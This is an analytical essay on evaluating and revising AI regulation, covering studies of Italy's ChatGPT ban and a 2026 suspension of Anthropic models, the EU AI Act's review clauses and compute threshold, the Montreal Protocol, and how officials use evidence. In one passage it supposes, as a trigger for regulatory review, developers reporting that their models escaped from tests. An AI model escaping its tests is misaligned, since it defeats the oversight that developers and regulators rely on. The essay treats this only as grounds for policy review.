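Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) finished *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* on 20 April, while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the GitHub users they studied published a release, a finished version of their software, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. This figure needs careful interpretation because the effect appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of users' activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians turned to tools for getting round the block, and suggested that setting these up had taken time away from work.

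A year later the same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). Using more users and different measures, they found no general effect on experienced programmers, apart from a slight drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to get something done on the first two working days. One explanation is that ChatGPT's errors had been slowing them down. An official who had quoted the "50%" in April 2023 would have had to withdraw it.

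*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few days is too short a period to study work that goes through cycles of design, writing and testing. It found a loss of 6.4% over 16 weeks, and it found that novices had benefited most from access to ChatGPT. This contradicts the 2024 result for less experienced users.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the different lengths of the studies, and they also used different measures. The 2024 paper recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, so it would miss somebody who worked every day but got less done. Bonabi and colleagues added up several kinds of activity. The longer study covers the whole ban and is the better guide to how much output was lost, but the results for novices point in opposite directions, so the 6.4% figure calls for caution. The studies also don't show what a permanent ban would do. During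 this one, programmers still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network.

More important, all three papers measure the ban's drawbacks, but none measures whether it made personal data safer, which was Italy's reason for imposing it. A government that read only this research would see drawbacks and no benefit. This imbalance is common because researchers can measure programmers' output from public records but have no such records for privacy.

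### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US export order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a sharper shock. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports legal commentators' view that it was the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The order covered foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Researchers therefore could not compare countries with and without access, as they had for Italy.

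Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared people instead of countries. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within seven days. Access to Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so Hua could look for an effect both when programmers lost the model and when they regained it.

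The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The 95% interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect may well be zero. Hua also ran a placebo test comparing two periods when nobody had the model, which should show no difference. The test gave a difference of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant either but was larger than the estimated effect. The method is evidently too imprecise to detect a small effect.

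There are other reasons not to conclude that the suspension was harmless. Projects had already accepted about 93% of these programmers' changes before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, because in a sample of about 2,000 changes, the programmers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves. Three quarters of the group's work during the suspension named Opus 4.8, a good substitute. The programmers had also used Fable 5 for only three days, so they had hardly come to depend on it. The evidence suggests that a short suspension of a very new model did little visible damage to programmers who had a nearly as good alternative. It would be unwise to extend that conclusion to a longer suspension or to other kinds of user.

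As with Italy, there is no estimate of the benefit, and in this case nobody could have measured it. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An evaluator can't test whether an order achieved its purpose if the government hasn't said what the purpose was. Some secrecy may have been justified at the time, but a government could give the details to a cleared evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion later.

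### What to arrange before a rule starts

Most of these studies depended on luck. Hua could tell which model a programmer had used because Anthropic's coding tool adds the model's name to its work by default. There would have been no study if Anthropic had chosen a different default. Even so, the study could find the name on only about 1% of the relevant changes, and that share fell during the suspension. A government that wants to know the effects of its rule has to plan the evaluation while it is writing the rule.

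Researchers need to collect baseline data first, because they can't go back for it later. The baseline should describe the situation before companies began to react to a rule, which may be long before the rule applies. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and fines became possible a year after that. Companies could have started to adjust at any of those dates, or while the law was still a draft. A baseline from July 2026, just before fines became possible, would have missed most of that adjustment. A good baseline also covers several periods, so that researchers can see trends that had already begun.

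The government should also specify in advance which outcomes count, ideally at least one for each of the four questions. If it chooses them after seeing the data, somebody will find a measure that improved. Testing many measures raises the risk of a false positive, much as retesting does in a living review. With 20 unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% significance level, the risk of at least one false positive is 64%.

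Regulators can deliberately create a comparison group by introducing a rule in stages. The best example comes from finance. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tested the effect of lifting certain limits on short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and bet that the price will fall. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes how the Commission lifted the limits for every third stock in an index of 3,000 companies and kept them for the rest. The pilot ran for about two years. The Commission picked the stocks by a mechanical rule, so neither companies nor officials could choose who took part. But it published the list nine months early, which gave investors time to adjust, so here too the baseline has to predate the announcement.

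A city could study the effects of an AI hiring law by phasing it in at random. It could randomly divide large employers into three equal groups, require audits from one group in the first year, another in the second and the last in the third, then compare job applicants' results across the groups. An agency that can't inspect everyone at once has to choose whom to inspect first, and a lottery is fairer than most ways of choosing, though some employers will complain that the order is unfair.

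Choosing by lottery which companies a rule applies to won't work for the developers of the most advanced models. There are only about a dozen of them, too few for a lottery to produce comparable groups, and no government would want to exempt a dangerous model for the sake of an experiment. Evaluators will have to rely instead on detailed case studies and on comparing each company with its own past.

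Evaluators also need the rule to give them a legal right to the data. Public sources can disappear. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed the text of a safety framework but kept the same web address or version label. A regulator could prevent such losses by keeping a copy of every version. For data that companies don't publish, such as logs or complaints, the rule should state who may see them and how they will be protected.

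Finally, the rule should name an evaluator, or at least say how to appoint one, and set aside money that lasts until the effects are likely to show. Without a named evaluator, the job falls to academics who happen to take an interest, and they will study what they can measure cheaply. This section alone covers four studies of programmers' output. What a legislature must do once it has the results depends on the rule's review clause.

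### Trials in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The UN panel lists sandboxes among the tools available to governments. They seem well suited to testing rules because the regulator already supervises the trial and has access to the data.

However, sandboxes as usually run provide little evidence of what a rule would do elsewhere. The companies volunteer, so they are probably more careful than average, or at least more confident. They also know that officials are watching, which may change how they behave, as Hua notes of programmers in trials. There is often no comparison group, so if ten companies complete a sandbox without an accident, the reason may be only that they were careful already and behaved well because they were observed.

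A regulator could learn much more from the same sandbox by running a randomised trial inside it. For example, the regulator might be unsure whether a doctor should check every answer from a chatbot that advises patients, or only a sample. The company could randomly assign patients to one arrangement or the other and count serious errors in each group. This would test the requirement the regulator has to decide on, and the company's carefulness would bias the comparison less because it affects both groups.

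A small start-up may never have enough patients for such a trial. If errors reached 2% of patients with full checking and 3% with sampling, each group would need about 3,800 patients for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several sandboxes, perhaps in different countries, could run the same trial and combine their results if they agreed beforehand on what counts as an error. Patients in the riskier group would also need to consent, and the regulator would have to stop the trial if that group did clearly worse.

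### When agencies judge their own work

The agency that enforces a rule usually holds the best data on it and has the most to lose from a bad result. In New York, the agency found one violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible violations. If even half of those were real, the agency's count was far too low. The agency need not have been dishonest. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little effort to look for violations. An agency that works like this will find few violations and can then mistake the low number for compliance. An agency can also be biased toward finding too many problems, for example if it wants a larger budget.

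Governments have the same conflict of interest over their own use of AI. State auditors also examined how New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting or more tools, but neither would show that the city uses them well. At the federal level, Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could use public records to verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements for agencies. The public can't tell whether agencies met some of the others without publishing anything.

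Outside auditors are the obvious remedy, and the city agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in the comptroller's audit. But the hiring law took effect in July 2023 and the audit appeared in December 2025, so poor enforcement continued for more than two years before anyone with access to the files described it. The auditors examined enforcement but did not determine whether the law had made hiring fairer, and it seems that nobody else has either.

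A cheaper check could run every year. The agency would keep inspecting companies as it does now, and an outside auditor would reinspect a random sample of them without first seeing the agency's findings. The share of violations the agency had missed would indicate how reliable its figures are for the other companies. The sample could be small, since checking 32 companies was enough to expose the problem in New York.

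## Legal provisions for revising rules when evidence changes

A study showing that a rule has failed changes nothing unless someone with legal authority reopens the rule. When legislatures write a rule, they can provide for later changes by requiring a review by a set date, making the rule expire, letting another body amend part of it, putting the details in a code that is easier to replace, or naming an event that will change what the rule requires. The EU AI Act uses most of these, and the first results came in 2026.

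### Who acts, and what happens if nobody does

| Device | Who sets it off | Evidence required | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The authority named in the law, by a set date | Often the reviewer decides | The rule stays as it is |
| Expiry date | The calendar | Whatever persuades the legislature to renew | The rule ends |
| Delegated power to amend | An executive body, such as the European Commission | Whatever criteria the legislature wrote into the power | The old list or number stays |
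| Code of practice | The regulator, with the people who draft the code | No fixed requirement | Companies keep following the old code |
| Condition set in advance | The event, or the official who certifies it | The fact named in the law | The change waits, unless there is a final date |

An expiry date puts the most pressure on a legislature, but it doesn't guarantee a serious review. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. An expiry date is also risky for a safety rule, because opponents can end the rule by blocking a single renewal vote.

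The AI Act's closest thing to an expiry date is the time limit on the Commission's power to amend parts of it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, most of this power lasts for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the term ends.

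The Commission also proposed making the start date of some rules depend on a condition set in advance. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for most high-risk AI systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the final date. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan for, and it stops the Commission from controlling when the rules start by choosing when to confirm readiness.

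Codes of practice should be the quickest to update. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate to show that they meet their duties. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve these codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect. This saves a step at each revision, but the Act sets no deadline for revising them.

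### The EU's first yearly review

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the Act's lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, the Commission must also consider whether the high-risk list needs entirely new areas and whether the AI Office has enough power and staff. It must review the entire Act by August 2029 and its enforcement by August 2031. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. Article 112 sets no penalty for a late review.

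The Commission has published only one yearly review so far, on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. It had asked member states for their views in May and June 2025, collected 547 responses to a public consultation that summer, and examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor. The incidents dated from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the review came out.

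The European Commission sorted the incidents by which part of the law, if any, covered them. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 30% deserved closer study, two thirds of them as possible grounds for a ban and one third as possible additions to the high-risk list. Those shares would be roughly 760 and 380 incidents. The Commission gave few exact proportions because the database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident reliably.

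The consultation is weaker evidence. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. But the Commission counted anyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the current lists, so the figures don't measure how many respondents were actually satisfied.

The review left the high-risk list unchanged and identified one potential gap in the bans: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation didn't cover these systems because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It marked several other uses for monitoring, including mental-health chatbots, debt collection and financial scams. One member state had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute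 malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and added it to the monitoring list. Hugging Face disclosed its breach two months after the review came out, though the suggested ban might not have covered the agents involved.

Parliament and the Council quickly closed the gap on sexual images and abuse material by adopting two new bans on 8 July, which have applied since 2 December. The amending law mentions the yearly review, but the review probably didn't prompt the bans. Member states' comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that they were already arguing about new prohibitions by early March, more than two months before the Commission published its findings. In January, the Commission had also opened its investigation of images made with Grok. The consultation may have influenced the negotiators informally, but public anger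 about such images seems a likelier cause than a report that came out late in the negotiations.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the Commission change the high-risk list through a delegated act, which amends a limited part of a law without a full legislative process. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and that it poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

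Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. By comparison, the 2026 amendments took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though EU institutions treated them as urgent. A use outside the eight areas still needs full legislation, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until 2028.

The amendments didn't change Article 7, but they will make it harder to use. In 2025 the member states thought it premature to change the high-risk list because nobody had yet applied the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council have since postponed those rules, so the same objection will probably apply to the yearly reviews of 2026 and 2027.

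This is a good reason not to judge whether the rules work, but it doesn't justify failing to judge whether an unlisted use does harm, since researchers can study people who use a therapy chatbot without waiting for the EU to regulate it. The Commission did consider harm data for AI that helps people teach themselves, and left it off the list partly because it had found no incidents. But the incident databases mostly record what journalists report, and a chatbot that gradually harms lonely people may produce few news stories.

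### How the compute threshold goes out of date

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to amend this threshold by delegated act. The full wording, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a change "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. It doesn't specify how to decide when a change is necessary.

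Suppose a certain capability takes exactly 10²⁵ operations to train today, and the amount needed falls threefold each year. This rate is an assumption. After *t* years, a model with the same capability would need

10²⁵ / 3ᵗ

operations. After two years that is 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, so a developer could build an equally capable model and escape the presumption. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the threshold after about 2.1 years. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, but somebody would have to notice it first.

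Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The last column below assumes fourfold annual growth for a developer that starts exactly at the threshold.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Operations used by a developer who follows the past trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
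| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its original value to keep covering models with the same capability, or raise it sixteenfold to cover only the largest models. Better measurements of either trend wouldn't settle which to do, because that depends on the threshold's purpose.

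Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They consider it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with a compute threshold, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. Their recommendation fits the legal definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is still dangerous after a better one comes out. The Commission could deal with this by raising the threshold and using the same delegated power to add tests of dangerous capabilities, which would catch smaller models directly. Such tests would also help because, as Erben and colleagues describe, some models now gain ability by doing more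 computing when they answer, so training compute alone predicts less about what they can do.

Governments also have economic reasons to want a different number. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A September copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10²⁵, after the year's amendments. While the number stays the same, the presumption covers more and more large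 models, which takes up officials' time, but misses small, efficient ones.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit the technology, the scientific literature and accepted standards. It must consult academics, companies and open-source developers, among others, and consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply. These criteria are more useful than "when necessary", but the department can only send recommendations to the legislature, whereas the Commission can change the EU threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's review process has not yet led to any changes.

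### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most complete precedent for building revision into a rule. Since 1990, its member countries have had to reassess their controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts. The three panels study the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and substitutes and their costs.

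Countries can then adjust the timetable for reducing any chemical the treaty already covers. They first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every member six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

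The system allowed countries to tighten the rules quickly. The original treaty would have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their own date forward to 1996. The third panel probably mattered a great deal, because governments are more willing to set an early date if they know industry can meet it. AI has no comparable panel that regularly reports what stricter controls would cost.

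*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping scientific assessment separate from regulation protects the credibility of the science. The Protocol keeps them separate, since its panels advise and governments decide, but it also guarantees that governments will consider the advice. The UN committee on atomic radiation, which the paper describes as an early model for such panels, has no regulatory powers and depends on other bodies to act on its findings. The UN panel on AI is in a similar position. Its findings go to a global dialogue that cannot adjust anything, because no worldwide treaty sets numerical limits on AI.

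AI also lacks much of what made the ozone limits easy to adjust. Governments could count tonnes of each chemical and weight them by how much ozone each destroyed, and scientists could check the result by measuring the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, which is a much poorer guide to harm. Chemical companies could sell substitutes that did roughly the same job, but there is no obvious substitute for a model whose most useful skill, such as finding software flaws, is also its most dangerous.

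A four-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. AI does resemble the ozone case in one respect, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and about a dozen develop the most advanced models. But the United States helped lead the ozone negotiations, whereas it voted against appointing the members of the UN panel on AI.

Even without a treaty, legislators can copy the Protocol's division between what officials may adjust and what needs new consent. The EU has partly done this. The Commission can add a use within an existing area, but only legislators can add an area or a ban.

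### What information should prompt a change

In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules in the light of new knowledge and also work to produce that knowledge. In a well-known example, the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years with help from independent scientists. The agency has often missed this deadline, and campaigners have then gone to court to get a new one. A right to sue helps enforce a review requirement but doesn't ensure that the review is done well.

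AI frameworks are usually vague about when they should be revised, and none of the four that Kolt and colleagues compared specifies what should prompt a change. NIST calls its voluntary framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews with public comment. The EU can update its rules through delegated acts and codes of practice. China issued its rules on generative AI as interim measures. Presidents could change Biden's 2023 executive order on AI at any time, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This kind of adaptability lets a new government abolish a framework regardless of the evidence.

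The Commission's first review gives some of the criteria for revising the EU's rules. A new ban can be justified only if a practice is harmful, the current bans don't cover it, and other EU laws fail to address it. A use can be added to the high-risk list only if its risk is comparable to those of uses already listed, and the Commission has ruled out acting on novelty or public concern alone. But it didn't specify how many incidents would be enough or how severe they must be.

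A vague standard can keep a rule current without any amendment, as in the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes. If a system could foreseeably produce such images, its developer needs adequate safeguards. The amending law treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them much less likely. Developers will therefore have to update their safeguards as the technology for blocking these images improves. The disadvantage is that a developer can't be sure whether its safeguards are adequate at any given time.

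Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete results, for example by amending a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability. They reason that the harm from waiting can multiply when a failure spreads between connected systems, while each extra safeguard adds only its own burden. This is convincing for AI that runs power grids or trades on financial markets, although less so for software that marks homework, where mistakes do real harm but don't usually spread.

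A sensible middle course would be for the law to specify what triggers a review and let the authority decide the outcome. For instance, if two developers reported that their models had escaped from tests, the law could give the Commission three months to publish a reasoned decision on whether to amend the rules. A threshold could also fall by a set factor each year unless the Commission decided otherwise, as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, and it would no longer become outdated if the Commission did nothing. The factor might turn out to be wrong, so it would still need periodic review.

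### Certainty, lobbying and deregulation

Every revision makes planning harder for the companies that have to obey the rules. Early in 2026, Finland objected in the Council of the EU that adding new bans to the amendments would reduce predictability and delay their adoption. Its worry about timing was justified, because the law postponing the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to start on 2 August. Companies had known about the proposal since November, but until the final weeks a careful company had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. A company that prepared early may decide to wait next time.

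Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement therefore gives developers at least 16 more months to put systems on the market that may never have to meet the requirements.

Reopening a rule also gives lobbyists another chance to influence it, and large companies have the resources to use every chance. Of the 547 responses to the Commission's consultation, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society organisations and 5 from consumer organisations. Even so, most respondents didn't ask the Commission to remove anything from either list. The narrow scope may have helped, since a yearly review of two lists gives lobbyists less to push for than reopening the whole Act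 would. Narrow, frequent revisions therefore seem safer than broad, occasional ones, though small organisations may not have the staff to respond every year.

A government can also present deregulation as learning from experience. The amendments of July 2026 weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, so that companies now have to "support the development" of that understanding. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing stakeholders' experience and data showing that the duty added to the burden on companies, especially small ones. They cited nothing on whether staff had come to understand AI better. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if there is a demonstrable risk of harm. Legislators may set themselves a lower standard than they set the Commission, but here the lower standard made it easier to relax a rule than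 to tighten one.

The amendments as a whole are harder to describe as deregulation, because the technical standards were late and the same law added two bans and extended the AI Office's powers over some AI systems. A fair way to judge each change is by the evidence that reached the people who made it. Gaikwad and colleagues propose checking whether a revision changes what an institution does, and whether information about effects on the public can reach decision-makers. Companies could report the costs of staff training as soon as the duty applied, but nobody was responsible for finding out whether the training had helped.

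## Whether officials use the evidence they receive

A review clause can require an authority to consider a study, but the authority may still ignore the findings. Researchers who study policymaking usually distinguish three ways officials use evidence. Evidence can change a decision, change how officials understand a problem without leading to any particular decision, or help them defend a choice they have already made. All three can produce the same footnote in a policy document, so an outsider needs other signs to tell them apart.

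The best sign that evidence changed a decision is a dated draft from before the evidence arrived. California's SB 53 has such a draft. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In June, an expert group convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI that called for more transparency and for incident reporting. In July, Wiener added requirements for both to the bill. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener the year before, so Wiener may have used the report mainly as a guide to what the governor would sign.

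A change in officials' understanding is slower and leaves fewer traces. Researchers can ask officials what they believe before and after they see a finding, or check whether they start to ask new questions. The British test of Claude Mythos Preview seems to have changed ministers' understanding, since they wrote to businesses with more urgency but asked for much the same precautions as before.

The order of events can help show whether officials are using evidence to defend a decision rather than to make it. EU member states were arguing about new AI bans well before the Commission's yearly review came out, so the review can't have started the argument. Another sign is that officials cite only the findings that suit them. Defending a decision with evidence doesn't show that the evidence had any influence, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because the decision may be sound and the citation lets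 opponents check it.

### Experiments on mayors, cities and development officials

The most reliable way to detect whether research influences officials is to give a finding to some of them at random and withhold it from the others. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that did this, covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers reached the mayors through the country's National Confederation of Municipalities, according to Columbia Business School.

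In Hjort and colleagues' first experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs once they knew them. They valued large studies more than small ones but, on average, didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the second experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. That is a large effect for a single piece of information, although most of the informed mayors did what they would have done anyway. The researchers conclude that a lack of information may partly explain why governments fail to adopt policies that work.

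*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether 30 American cities used the evidence from their own trials. From 2015 to 2019, the cities ran 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the messages governments send. The researchers later followed up with 67 city departments and found that the cities had adopted the tested messages in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

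The strength of the evidence did little to predict which messages a city adopted. The best predictor was whether the city had already been sending a version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted changes to existing messages more often than new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia rather than the need to budget for new letters, because the pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did, so researchers' forecasts of their own influence are probably somewhat too high.

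The finding about strength of evidence is uncertain. The blogger Jason Collins gives the paper's adoption rates in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*. Cities adopted 25% of the messages that had seemed to do harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of those with a significant positive one. When the trials are ranked by size of effect, adoption was 17% in the bottom third and 38% in the top third. With about 24 trials in each third, the 95% interval for that 21-point difference runs from roughly −4 to 46 points. The 73 trials are therefore too few to tell whether the size of the effect mattered a great deal to the cities or not at all.

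In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers' beliefs about development programmes with those of researchers and of practitioners, such as the staff of international organisations. Before seeing any results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other groups and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Once shown results, participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and they paid little attention to confidence intervals. The second bias is called variance neglect (Vivalt, *Variance neglect*).

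A worked example shows why these habits matter. Suppose an official believes that a rule cuts AI incidents by *m* = 20%, with a standard deviation of *s* points, and a new study finds an effect of *x* = 0, with a standard error of *e* points. The standard way to combine the two gives each a weight that shrinks with the square of its uncertainty:

new belief = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

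| How sure the official was beforehand | New belief after a precise study (*e* = 5) | New belief after an imprecise study (*e* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly unsure (*s* = 10) | 4% | 16% |
| Twice as sure (*s* = 5) | 10% | 19% |

The fairly unsure official should almost stop believing that the rule works after the precise study, but barely change their mind after the imprecise one. An official who ignores the standard error will respond to both studies in the same way, overreacting to the imprecise one or underreacting to the precise one. In the second row, an official who is twice as sure for no good reason still estimates that the rule produces a 10% cut after seeing strong evidence that it does nothing.

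This mistake is easy to make with AI evaluations, because a score from only ten attempts has a wide margin of error. A minister who forgets the margin could interpret a rise from 3 successes to 5 as a large gain in ability.

### What carries over to AI

The role of inertia probably carries over best to AI governance. A regulator is probably more likely to act on a finding that changes a form it already uses, or a number it already has the power to amend, than on one that needs a new programme. This is a point in favour of the delegated powers and codes of practice in the EU AI Act, but an easy route for amendment isn't enough, since the EU hasn't changed its compute threshold.

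The 10-point effect in Brazil is less likely to carry over to decisions about advanced AI. Reminder letters are cheap, few people object to them and a mayor can order them alone. A rule on advanced AI may need a vote in parliament and will have well-funded opponents. The finding about letters was also settled and would still have been useful a few years later, whereas a finding about a particular model may be out of date before an official can act on it. None of the three studies tested evidence that goes out of date. On the other hand, decisions about advanced AI get far more attention from senior people than the wording of a city's letters, so inertia may matter less.

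Officials may also differ in which findings about AI they welcome. A regulator may hope to hear that a rule works, while a finance ministry may hope to hear that a model is safe enough to need no rule. If officials favour the results they hope for, the two could disagree more after reading the same report.

Briefings can also spread bad evidence. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a short account of the Brazilian study, warns that many motivated groups may try to persuade local leaders with selective evidence, and that the volume of evidence alone could overwhelm those leaders. If one briefing from researchers can move policy by 10 points, a briefing from an AI company may do the same.

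Similar experiments on officials who govern AI are hard to find, and an international one would be difficult to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 officials in each group. If they briefed half of the 163 countries that attended the Geneva Dialogue, they could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 20 percentage points, twice that of the Brazilian briefing. The United States, however, has more than 7,000 state legislators, many of whom vote on AI bills every year. Researchers could brief a random sample of them on a well-supported finding and see whether their bills and votes changed.

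### What citations can and can't show

*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) analysed nearly 150,000 articles on many policy topics and found that policy documents tend to cite papers that are already highly cited and widely read. The study suggests that policymakers trust such research more, though they may also just find it more easily.

Officials who rely on famous AI papers will tend to use old research, because papers take time to collect citations. The models a paper tested may be obsolete by the time it is widely cited.

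Citations are an especially poor measure of research's influence on AI laws, because statutes rarely cite research. Researchers must look instead at impact assessments, committee reports and consultation responses, where officials give their reasons. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined who cites research in public comments to US agencies, but this shows what outsiders submitted, not what the agencies used. Counting citations also misses what officials learn from conversations, and it includes references they add at the last minute to make a document look respectable. Reading the drafts in order, as with SB 53, takes much longer but reveals more about each case.

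### What the Geneva Dialogue did with the UN report

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave governments their first chance to respond together to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its preliminary report on Wednesday 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue opened the following Monday, so delegations had two full working days to read the report and consult their capitals.

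The organisers had also settled the subjects before the report existed. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, consultations since January had followed the same four themes as the meeting: AI's opportunities, divides in access and capacity, safety, and human rights. ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, wrote afterwards that the Dialogue had addressed the panel's findings through these themes. That overstates the connection, since the organisers could not have chosen the themes with the findings in mind. The panel was scheduled to present its work for one hour, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. However, more than 30 of its 40 members were due to attend, so delegates could also question them outside that session.

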